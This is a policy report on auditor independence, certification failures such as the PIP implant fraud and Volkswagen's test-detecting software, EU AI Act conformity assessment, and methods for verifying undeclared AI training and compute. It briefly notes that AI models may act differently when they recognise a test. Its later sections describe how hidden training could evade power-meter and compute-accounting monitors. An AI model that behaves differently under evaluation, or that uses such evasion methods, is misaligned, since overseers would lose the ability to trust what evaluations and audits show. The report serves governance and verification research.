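As with any count of violations, the fall could reflect better audits or less thorough inspections. The PCAOB's leadership changed and its budget shrank in the year to August 2026 (Ellis, 2026, *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*), but the decline began earlier, so these changes cannot explain all of it. The yearly figures for each firm also rest on few audits. Deloitte's rate of 5% comes from three deficient audits out of 64 (PCAOB), and even if those 64 had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between 1% and 13%. Counting how often companies later have to correct their accounts would provide an independent check.

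### Options for AI developers

Organisations that evaluate AI models can have a conflict of interest even when they charge nothing. Developers submit to evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator who publishes damaging findings may lose access to the next model. Developers can also use individually negotiated contracts to influence an evaluation's timing, scope and publication. Changing who pays would not remove these pressures unless evaluators also had a right to access models and publish their findings.

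If a regulator assigned auditors at random, a developer could not shop for a lenient one. But Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, and their organisations tend to specialise. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by AI models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Random assignment would change little if only one or two organisations could do a particular audit.

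Money for audits could come from a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or business customers in high-stakes sectors. The Gujarat experiment is only partial evidence for pooled fees. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether companies would accept a levy. Insurers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues see them as natural employers of auditors because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. However, an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe that would cost far more. An insurer competing for a developer's business might also prefer an auditor the developer likes.

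Fixed terms reduce an auditor's incentive to please a company in order to be rehired. California requires companies to switch greenhouse gas emissions verifiers every six years, according to Short and colleagues. An AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, so annual rotation would waste much of what it learns. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases. A term of several years that the developer can neither end early nor renew would give the auditor time to learn without making its income depend on a favourable report.

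An individual auditor may also hope for a job at the company they are auditing. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. Specialists are already scarce, however, and long cooling-off periods could make the shortage worse.

Re-audits may be easier for AI than for pollution. A river's chemistry changes between visits, but a second evaluator can repeat a test on the same model if the developer keeps the exact version and grants access. Interviews and judgements about a company's management are harder to repeat. Brundage and colleagues also recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw accreditation. California's auditor registry and the independence clauses in Illinois law address parts of the same problem. Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation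 will do little unless someone regularly checks the auditors' work.

### The case for letting developers pay

A developer that can hire its own auditor can start the audit as soon as a model is ready, without waiting for a regulator to set up a fund or run a selection process. It may also know better than a regulator which evaluators understand its systems. Developers have money, whereas philanthropy, which now pays for part of this work, may not keep up with demand. If developers cause the risk, it also seems fair for them to pay for checking it.

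Reputation may also protect quality. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to matter more in markets with a few large auditors. But they add that American experience shows even very concentrated markets need oversight. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may approve whatever they see. They recommend more research instead of a particular payment model, because few people have tested the alternatives.

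Developers can fund audits without choosing their auditors. A developer could pay a set fee into a pool while a regulator picks the auditor from a list of qualified organisations. Speed and expertise are stronger reasons than funding to let the developer choose, but the regulator could address much of this concern by assigning the auditor months before a model is ready. The developer could object to an auditor that lacked the right skills or worked for a competitor, but could not choose the replacement.

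## How certification works and why certified products can still break the rules

Even an honest, well-paid auditor can certify a product that breaks the rules, because a certificate covers much more than the auditor examined. A laboratory may test a single filter, and the certificate applies to every filter of that model the maker sells for the next five years.

### From standard to certificate

Suppose a company makes filters for factory chimneys, and the law requires a certificate before it can sell them. The table shows the usual steps a filter goes through.

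| Step | What somebody examines | What others then assume |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Experts agree on requirements that a laboratory can measure | A filter that meets them protects the public |
| Technical documentation | The maker's drawings, list of materials, risk analysis and test results | The documents describe the filter that the maker really builds |
| Testing | One filter, or a few, in a laboratory | The other filters are the same, and work as well in a factory |
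| Review | The documents, and often the maker's procedures | Staff follow the procedures when no reviewer is there |
| Certificate | Nothing new | The filter won't change in any way that matters |
| Surveillance | Records, the production line on the day of a visit, perhaps a few filters | The day of the visit was typical |
| Withdrawal | Failed audits, complaints and accidents | Somebody noticed the problem and reported it |

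Some laws let the maker do the review, while others require a notified body to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013), which gives guidance on medical devices, describes two ways a notified body can do the review. In a product assessment, it checks the design of a particular device. In a quality system assessment, it checks the maker's procedures for design, purchasing, production and complaints, and for medium-risk devices it reads the technical documentation of only a sample of products.

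A quality system assessment can cover hundreds of products, but it provides only indirect evidence about each one. The auditor learns that the company has a procedure for checking incoming materials and that somebody has filled in the forms, but this doesn't show that the right material went into the product.

### The breast implants that passed their audits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its breast implants with silicone gel approved for medical use. For years it filled many of them with industrial silicone instead. Up to 400,000 women received PIP implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014).

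According to the Commission, nobody discovered the fraud until 2010 because no laboratory tested the implants and notified bodies always announced their audits. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from TÜV's auditors. The technical documentation described a legal implant, and the auditors had no independent evidence that the factory was making a different one.

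PIP's fraud came to light because its implants ruptured unusually often. Doctors reported some of the ruptures, and the French regulator noticed the trend and recalled the implants in March 2010. The Commission believes better reporting would have exposed the fraud sooner.

A simple product test might also have revealed the wrong gel. If half of the implants in a warehouse contained it, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 97% of the time. The laboratory would have had to analyse the gel itself, since the implants might have passed a test of the shell's strength.

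Notified bodies already had the power to make surprise visits. One passage in the Commission's account states that they had never used it, while another states that they usually hadn't. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV should have done more. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* describes a French ruling that TÜV had been negligent. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, and another found negligence again in 2021. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to visit unannounced or to test devices, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. PIP had hidden such evidence from TÜV.

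### Surprise visits and product samples

In 2013, the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit every manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and more often if its devices were risky or there was reason to suspect a problem. On each visit, at least two auditors should spend at least a day there and take a recently made device, preferably from the production line, trace its materials and test it if necessary.

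The recommendation also deals with the practical problems of unannounced audits. Manufacturers should tell the notified body when they won't be producing a device, so that auditors don't arrive at an idle factory. If auditors need a visa, the manufacturer should give them an invitation with the date left blank. A notified body should be able to end the contract if it loses the right to enter without notice.

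Under the recommendation, auditors should also compare the amount of a critical raw material that a company has bought with the number of products it has made. This check could have caught PIP even during an announced visit. Suppose a company has made 10,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, or three tonnes in total. If it has bought only one tonne of approved gel, at least two-thirds of the gel came from somewhere else. To hide this, the company would have to forge purchase records, and its supplier's records could expose the forgery.

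However, the product test follows a procedure that the manufacturer wrote and the notified body approved, and the manufacturer may carry out the test while the auditor watches. If the procedure doesn't cover the composition of the gel, a surprise visit won't reveal a substitution.

The recommendation was not binding. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits and sample testing compulsory, but lowered the minimum frequency from one visit every three years to one every five. If the notified body chooses the year at random, a manufacturer has a 20% chance of a visit in any given year. But if the notified body never does more than the minimum, a manufacturer visited in the first year can expect no more visits until the next five-year cycle. Dresher and von Stengel studied this problem, in which the auditee can count the visits.

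### What the surprise audits achieved

No study has shown how much the surprise audits improved compliance. By February 2014, two years after the Commission and the member states had agreed on tighter controls, only five of the 22 notified bodies assessed by joint European teams had carried out any surprise audits. Another 14 had written the right to do so into their contracts or certificates but had not used it. In a June 2014 statement, republished in Wired-GOV's *Restoring confidence in medical devices*, the Commission admitted that there was "no reliable information" on how many such audits had taken place or what effect they had.

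Later figures from Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies for medical devices, are inconclusive. Certificate withdrawals rose by 45% in 2016, but Team-NB (2018) reported that they fell back to their earlier level the following year. The rise could reflect surprise audits, stricter notified bodies or companies dropping old products. A better test would have been to buy implants and other devices from hospitals before and after the change and analyse them.

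In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to end routine surprise audits, with little evidence for or against the change. Notified bodies would make unannounced or short-notice visits only "for cause", for example after an accident or a failed audit. The Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) argues that a fixed schedule adds little for companies that consistently comply. It estimates that a surprise audit costs about €12,000 at a small company and €49,000 at a large one. It puts the total cost at €126 million a year and estimates that the change would save about half of this.

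The same proposal would allow two years between ordinary audits for companies with good records and remove the five-year limit on certificates. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, supports the more targeted approach because notified bodies could concentrate on companies with worrying records.

A hidden violation may give inspectors no cause for a visit until it has hurt someone. Audits of PIP had found nothing, and few of the ruptures had been reported to the authorities, so the company would have seemed to deserve less attention. A company that knows it can avoid surprise visits by keeping its record clean also has a stronger reason to hide problems.

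Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026) offers a compromise in which every manufacturer would start at the highest level of surveillance and could move down after three years without problems, and again after six. Notified bodies would keep a secret plan for surprise audits, whose frequency would depend on the manufacturer's level. Team-NB's members earn fees from audits, so they have an interest in keeping audits in place. Still, companies with clean records would have some chance of a visit under the plan, and the earlier models suggest that deterrence depends on that chance.

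### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars, unlike PIP's implants, had passed a laboratory test. Before selling a model, a manufacturer had to run a sample car on rollers while instruments measured its exhaust. The rules fixed the temperature, the speeds and the length of the test so that results from different cars were comparable. Manufacturers therefore knew exactly what the test would involve.

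Volkswagen used software that recognised these conditions. For instance, a car on rollers follows a set pattern of speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected a test, it ran the car's pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. This was the same trick as the factory manager's, but software switched the controls on and off automatically in about 11 million cars.

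A predictable test can give misleading results even if nobody cheats. Engineers tune an engine for the speeds and temperatures at which regulators will measure it, and pay less attention to other conditions. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, reported that on the road, a group of modern diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted on average about seven times the European limit. That average alone doesn't show which manufacturers broke the law.

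The council expected diesel cars in the United States to be cleaner because American limits were stricter. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three of them with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. One car mostly stayed within the limit. The other two, both Volkswagens, emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, although both had passed tests in a Californian laboratory. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year and threatened not to approve its next models. The company then admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

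The researchers, who had not set out to find fraud, found the discrepancy because they measured the same cars in two ways, and Volkswagen's software could recognise only the laboratory test. Repeating that test would have produced the same clean result each time, just as the later audits in the earlier example miss whatever the first one missed.

Regulators then made tests harder to recognise. Since 2017, new models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The road test allows a range of routes, temperatures and driving styles, so software cannot easily identify it. Cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which regulators later cut to about 1.5 times. EU countries must also test some cars already on the market, so manufacturers can't prepare a special sample. The US regulator announced that it would add tests without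 telling manufacturers what they were, though the emissions limit stayed public.

AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if no developer has programmed them to.

### Who assesses an AI system under EU law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the same chain to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must also have a quality management system. Who checks compliance depends on the kind of AI system.

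| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies officially recognised standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

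A public authority takes the notified body's place for some biometric systems that the police or immigration services use.

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its monitoring of the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No independent body has to review the system before it goes on sale, and none issues a certificate.

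Such declarations generally suit products whose failure would do little harm, but the Act uses them for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Legislators explained that professional certifiers had little experience with these risks, so outside assessment should be limited at first. Providers also have some say in whether the rules apply. If a provider concludes that its hiring tool does only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, it can document its reasons and treat the tool as not high-risk.

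A notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, has access to the training and test data, and can ask for further tests or run them itself. It can examine the trained model directly only if other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. After certification, it must audit the quality system periodically. The Act does not require any of these audits to be unannounced, although the rules introduced after PIP also apply to AI in medical devices. National market surveillance authorities, the main outside check on self-assessed systems, can make surprise inspections and obtain products under a false identity.

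General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under a separate part of the Act, which does not use notified bodies or certificates.

### Moving dates and missing standards

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table shows the new dates, as given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission had also proposed to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but legislators rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. As of December 2026, therefore, these duties do not bind any provider, and nobody can yet say how well the assessments work.

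The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes a wish to have them in place before companies must comply. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, without giving a number. Standards are supposed to turn such phrases into something a provider can test.

CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that write the standards, have tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they may publish a standard without the usual final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. They would then address comments from that consultation in the next version. This saves time, but companies may start out following a standard with known faults.

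The first of the main standards is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it came into force. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as published, while the standards on risk management and trustworthiness, which would help a provider test the AI system itself, are still in development. PIP showed that a company can have a quality system that satisfies its auditors and still make a bad product.

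Publication alone also gives a provider no legal benefit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must first review a standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. In June 2026, shortly before EN 18286 was adopted, CEN's catalogue entry for it, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still marked the standard as not harmonised under the Act. Listing matters most for biometric systems, because their providers can choose self-assessment only if recognised standards or specifications cover the requirements. Otherwise, they must use a notified body.

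### Why an AI certificate ages quickly

A certified breast implant should stay the same from year to year, but an AI provider may change its system every week. Certificates under the Act last up to four years for stand-alone AI systems and up to five for AI in products, and a notified body can renew them after a reassessment.

Suppose each update has a 2% chance of breaking one of the Act's requirements without anyone noticing. After a year, the system has a 78% chance of still complying if it is updated monthly, but only 35% if it is updated weekly. The 2% figure is illustrative, and good testing by the provider would lower it, but the example shows why the number of updates can matter more than the age of the certificate.

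The Act deals with this by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants. If the company starts offering it to help decide whom to dismiss, the system needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed. Retraining it every month on new applications does not require one if the original documentation described this. This exception lets systems that learn from new data stay on the market, but it relies on the provider having foreseen what they might learn.

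The difficult cases are unplanned changes that don't alter the system's purpose, such as replacing the language model inside the ranking system with a newer one. The provider needs a new assessment if the change affects compliance, but an assessment may be the only reliable way to find out whether it does. Small updates may also add up to a large change even though none looked substantial.

Experience with medical devices suggests that such decisions will cause disputes. The Commission's cost study found that notified bodies and manufacturers had no agreed criteria for a substantial change. Notified bodies charge about €52,500 on average to review a change to a device's technical documentation, so a manufacturer has a good reason to call a change minor. The Commission wants manufacturers to agree on some changes with the notified body in advance, which it expects to save about €478 million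 a year. An AI provider that assesses its own system pays no such fee, but it must decide alone whether a change is substantial.

A system can also stop complying even if nobody changes it. A hiring system that ranked applicants fairly when its provider tested it may be less fair a few years later, because different people apply or applicants have learned what raises their ranking. This is why the Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, but the provider of a self-assessed system again collects the evidence itself.

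Some of these problems are easier to fix for software than for implants. A certificate could name the exact version the assessor examined, so buyers could see how many updates had followed. The provider could also rerun the original tests automatically after every update, at little cost. But engineers would soon know those tests well and might tune the system to pass them, so an outside assessor would need to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

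## Finding activity that was never declared

An assessor can test every version of a certified AI system and learn nothing about a system the company never mentioned. In the earlier example, a clean audit lowered the chance of a violation from 20% to 11%. If the violators had moved their polluting work to an undeclared second plant instead of switching off their filters, audits of the first plant would have caught none of them, and the chance would have stayed at 20% after any number of clean audits.

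Arms control inspectors have worked for decades on finding undeclared activity, because a government that wants a secret weapon won't declare the factory that makes it.

### Checking what a state has declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium to make them. These checks are called safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material, and its plants keep accounts of it much as a bank does of money. For each period, inspectors calculate

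missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and has 102 kg left. Eight kilograms are unaccounted for, which is roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But all four figures are measurements. If their combined error has a standard deviation of 8 kg, or 1% of what the plant receives, a plant that has lost nothing will show a gap at least this large about one year in six. An inspector who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm has to ignore gaps below about 13 kg, and has a 95% chance of catching a theft only if it is at least 26 kg.

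Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. During 2014, states submitted almost a million accounting entries and more than 23,000 seals were in use, according to the IAEA (2015).

Short-notice random inspections cover material that passes through a plant between scheduled visits. In one version, the operator of a fuel factory records each delivery in a locked electronic mailbox before it knows whether an inspection will follow, and keeps the material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors then arrive at random and compare a sample of the material with the entries. By the time the operator learns of the inspection, it can no longer change its entries.

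### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and reported nothing seriously wrong. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had built a secret nuclear programme alongside the declared one. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre the earlier inspectors had visited, in buildings that were not on their list. More precise accounting in the declared buildings would have revealed little of it.

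The IAEA already had the right to ask for a special inspection elsewhere in a country, but it had never used that right to look for an undeclared site. After Iraq, it began to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct.

In an early case in 1992, samples from a declared laboratory in North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and satellite images pointed to two places where it might have stored the waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Evidence from a declared site had exposed a probable undeclared activity, but the IAEA could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

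### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. The IAEA says its main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), a state that adopts it must disclose its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every stage of that cycle from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture and export of related equipment. This gives inspectors more figures to compare. For example, if a state's workshops have made parts for 1,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) but its declared plant contains 600, the state has to account for the parts for the other 400.

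The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places outside the routine list. They must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already inspecting the same site, according to the IAEA. They can examine records, look around, measure radiation and take environmental samples.

An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic uranium particles. Enrichment changes the proportions of uranium's isotopes, and escaped particles preserve the new proportions for years. A plant that has declared enrichment up to 5% should not contain particles enriched to 60%. Cleaning a room before a visit is therefore much less effective than switching a filter back on. But a particle doesn't always show where the enrichment happened. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran attributed it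 to imported second-hand centrifuge parts, and later analysis supported this explanation for most of the particles.

Satellite images can show new buildings or cooling equipment but not what happens inside, so the IAEA uses them to help decide where to send inspectors. It analysed more than 400 images in 2014. That year, it used complementary access 78 times, compared with more than 2,700 inspections and design checks.

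The additional protocol is voluntary. In 2023, 181 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and 136 of them also had an additional protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA had weaker powers to look for secret work in the other 45.

### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared chemical plants, and Article IX also lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state. The request must include information that supports the suspicion, and the accused state cannot simply refuse, as The National (2026) reports. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can block an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

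The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, although they can monitor vehicles leaving. Four and a half days is long enough to hide documents, but may be too short to dismantle a production line and remove every chemical trace.

Chemical companies and armies have legitimate secrets, so the convention allows "managed access". The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also let inspectors enter a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. If 5 of a site's 50 rooms contain weapons work and the inspectors choose 20 at random, they have a 93% chance of entering at least one of the five. When the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort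 to show in another way that it isn't breaking the rules.

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), no state had ever used this right by mid-2026. This could mean that the threat of an inspection deters violations, or that nobody believes the threat. If deterrence works, states should rarely have serious suspicions about each other. If states avoid the procedure because of its political consequences, they should sometimes have serious suspicions but not request inspections.

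Events in Syria and Sudan fit the second explanation better. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. In April 2025, the United States announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before (*U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, Arms Control Today). That October, Human Rights Watch called for an OPCW investigation, including a challenge inspection, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. In March 2026, the United States asked Sudan to declare its chemical munitions and any production facilities (United States, 2026).

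Several countries have since asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step that Article IX also allows. On 23 November 2026, the OPCW's director-general said that the Executive Council was considering the matter and that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). The next day, member states approved a list of African members for the council's next term that left out Sudan (Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*). There were still no reports that any country had requested a challenge inspection.

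A government that requests an inspection of another state has to accuse it in public and may reveal how its spies learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the government that made the request looks foolish, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. Lack of money could become another obstacle. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States has not paid its share, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). As in Lukyanov's capacity trap, a state with something to hide may conclude that inspectors can't come.

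These problems arise because an inspection can't start until somebody makes an accusation. An agency that must visit a fixed number of randomly chosen sites every year doesn't have to accuse anyone, and it inspects often enough that everyone believes it will use its power to do so.

### Hidden training runs and hidden data centres

A developer's undeclared activity might be a training run it left out of its reports, or a powerful model that only its own staff use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into accounting for everything that known data centres do and checking that there are no secret ones. The second task matters most for a treaty between rival states. A company that already owns or rents large data centres could hide a run in one of them more easily than it could build a secret one.

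The search for secret data centres can start with chip records. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips and their key components, so an agency could follow each new chip from the factory to its destination. Records of chips already in use are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

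Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a classifier spotted every facility above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 such chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners try to conceal them.

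Some important AI research needs far less computing power. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 GPUs. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Six of the eight proposed AI agreements and verification plans that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include challenge inspections. An inspector inside a known data centre can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with purchase records. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a secret model, so the inspector also needs to know what the chips have been doing.

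### Reconciling the chip-hours

Compute accounting applies the method of nuclear accounting to computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as showing that a large enough share of the available chip-hours did not go into a large training run. The operator keeps a register of workloads, and the inspector checks whether they add up to that share.

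As an illustration, suppose a developer has 25,000 chips and an auditor examines a 100-day period. The auditor estimates how much time each declared activity really needed, with a margin of error for each estimate.

| | Chip-hours (millions) | Standard error (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Available (25,000 chips × 24 hours × 100 days) | 60.0 | Close to 0 |
| Main declared training run | 30.0 | 1.5 |
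| Smaller declared runs and experiments | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Answering customers' requests | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| Repairs and idle time | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Unexplained | 7.2 | 3.4 |

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 7.2 million chip-hours are enough for about 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The gap could therefore hide the entire training run of a model near that threshold.

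The gap could also be a measurement error. If the individual errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.4 million. An honest developer would show a gap of 7.2 million or more about once in 60 such periods, and the 95% range for the true gap is 0.6 to 13.8 million. The auditor has good reason to ask questions, but can't tell whether the gap comes from a few untidy experiments or a large secret run.

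On the same figures, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would investigate gaps above 5.6 million chip-hours and catch a hidden run of 7.2 million about 69% of the time. For the auditor to have a 95% chance of catching it, a run would have to use at least 11 million chip-hours, or nearly a fifth of the data centre's capacity. The estimate for customers' requests contributes the most error. Halving that error alone would lower the 11 million to just under 9 million.

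Repeating the exercise every quarter won't help if the auditor always overestimates how much computing customers' requests need. A dishonest developer could also claim that customers used 19.2 million chip-hours instead of 12 million, and the gap would disappear. The auditor therefore needs independent evidence that the declared work took place. One proposal is to rerun randomly chosen parts of that work on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results.

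### What a power meter can add

A meter on the data centre's electricity supply can miss hidden work, even though every calculation uses energy and the operator doesn't control the meter. This is because the energy each operation uses varies with the hardware's settings and the kind of calculation. Suppose the declared work could honestly have used anywhere between 100 and 130 units of energy, and the energy for cooling and other overheads could fall anywhere within a 10-unit range. An operator that used as little energy as possible for both could use 40 units on hidden work without exceeding the total an honest operator might have used.

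*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out this limit using measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips. With a power meter alone, the upper bound on hidden work in the worst case is 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. The paper also describes a schedule that hides at least 41%. If the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions, the upper bound falls to 5.9%. In the data centre above, that would be about 3.5 million chip-hours, less than half of the unexplained gap.

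The pattern of power use over time may reveal more than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre whose operator claimed to be running only finished models. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the paper's method detected at least 96% of them in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

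A day contains 288 such recordings, so an honest operator would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the recordings into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. This test caught 87% of runs that used the best hiding strategy they tried. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with that strategy took 93% more computing, so hiding would be expensive even when it worked.

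All the power traces in that study came from a simulation, and other regular workloads can produce the same rhythm. The method also can't distinguish a small permitted run from a large forbidden one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) finds that a monitor of this type stops flagging hidden training if the recordings used to set its baseline for normal work already include some training. It raises no extra alarms on declared work either, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong. Someone therefore has to be sure that no training is running when the baseline is recorded.

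### Undisclosed models and the people who know about them

Internal use of a secret model is harder to find than the training run that produced it. If a company's researchers run the model on 200 of the 25,000 chips for 100 days, they use 480,000 chip-hours, about a seventh of the standard error in the example. The power meter won't reveal this use, because running a secret model looks much like running a public one. An auditor could search access logs and stored model files, but the company controls both.

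The staff who use the model know that it exists, and any of them could report it. If 50 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only five people know, it is about 10%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues often share loyalties and fears. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but warn that the results depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

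Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers separately and compare their answers, but skilled liars may pass. Both methods depend on staff knowing what the company has declared, since an engineer who doesn't know can't report that a model was left out.

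### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. The table combines those ratings with the other papers' findings.

| Method | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Don't cover a developer's own chips |
| Trade data on chips | Usable now; a full chip registry needs more engineering | Many existing chips have no traced owner |
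| Data-centre inspections | Usable now | Labour-intensive, and can't show past computing |
| Satellite images | Usable now | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Total power use of a site | Usable now | Doesn't show what the chips compute |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now | Depend on staff being willing to talk |
| Software that recognises training from usage data | Usable if the operator cooperates | Unproven against deliberate evasion |
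| Detecting hidden training from power patterns | Research | Tested mainly in simulations |
| Full compute accounting with partial reruns | Research | Needs trusted computers and better error estimates |
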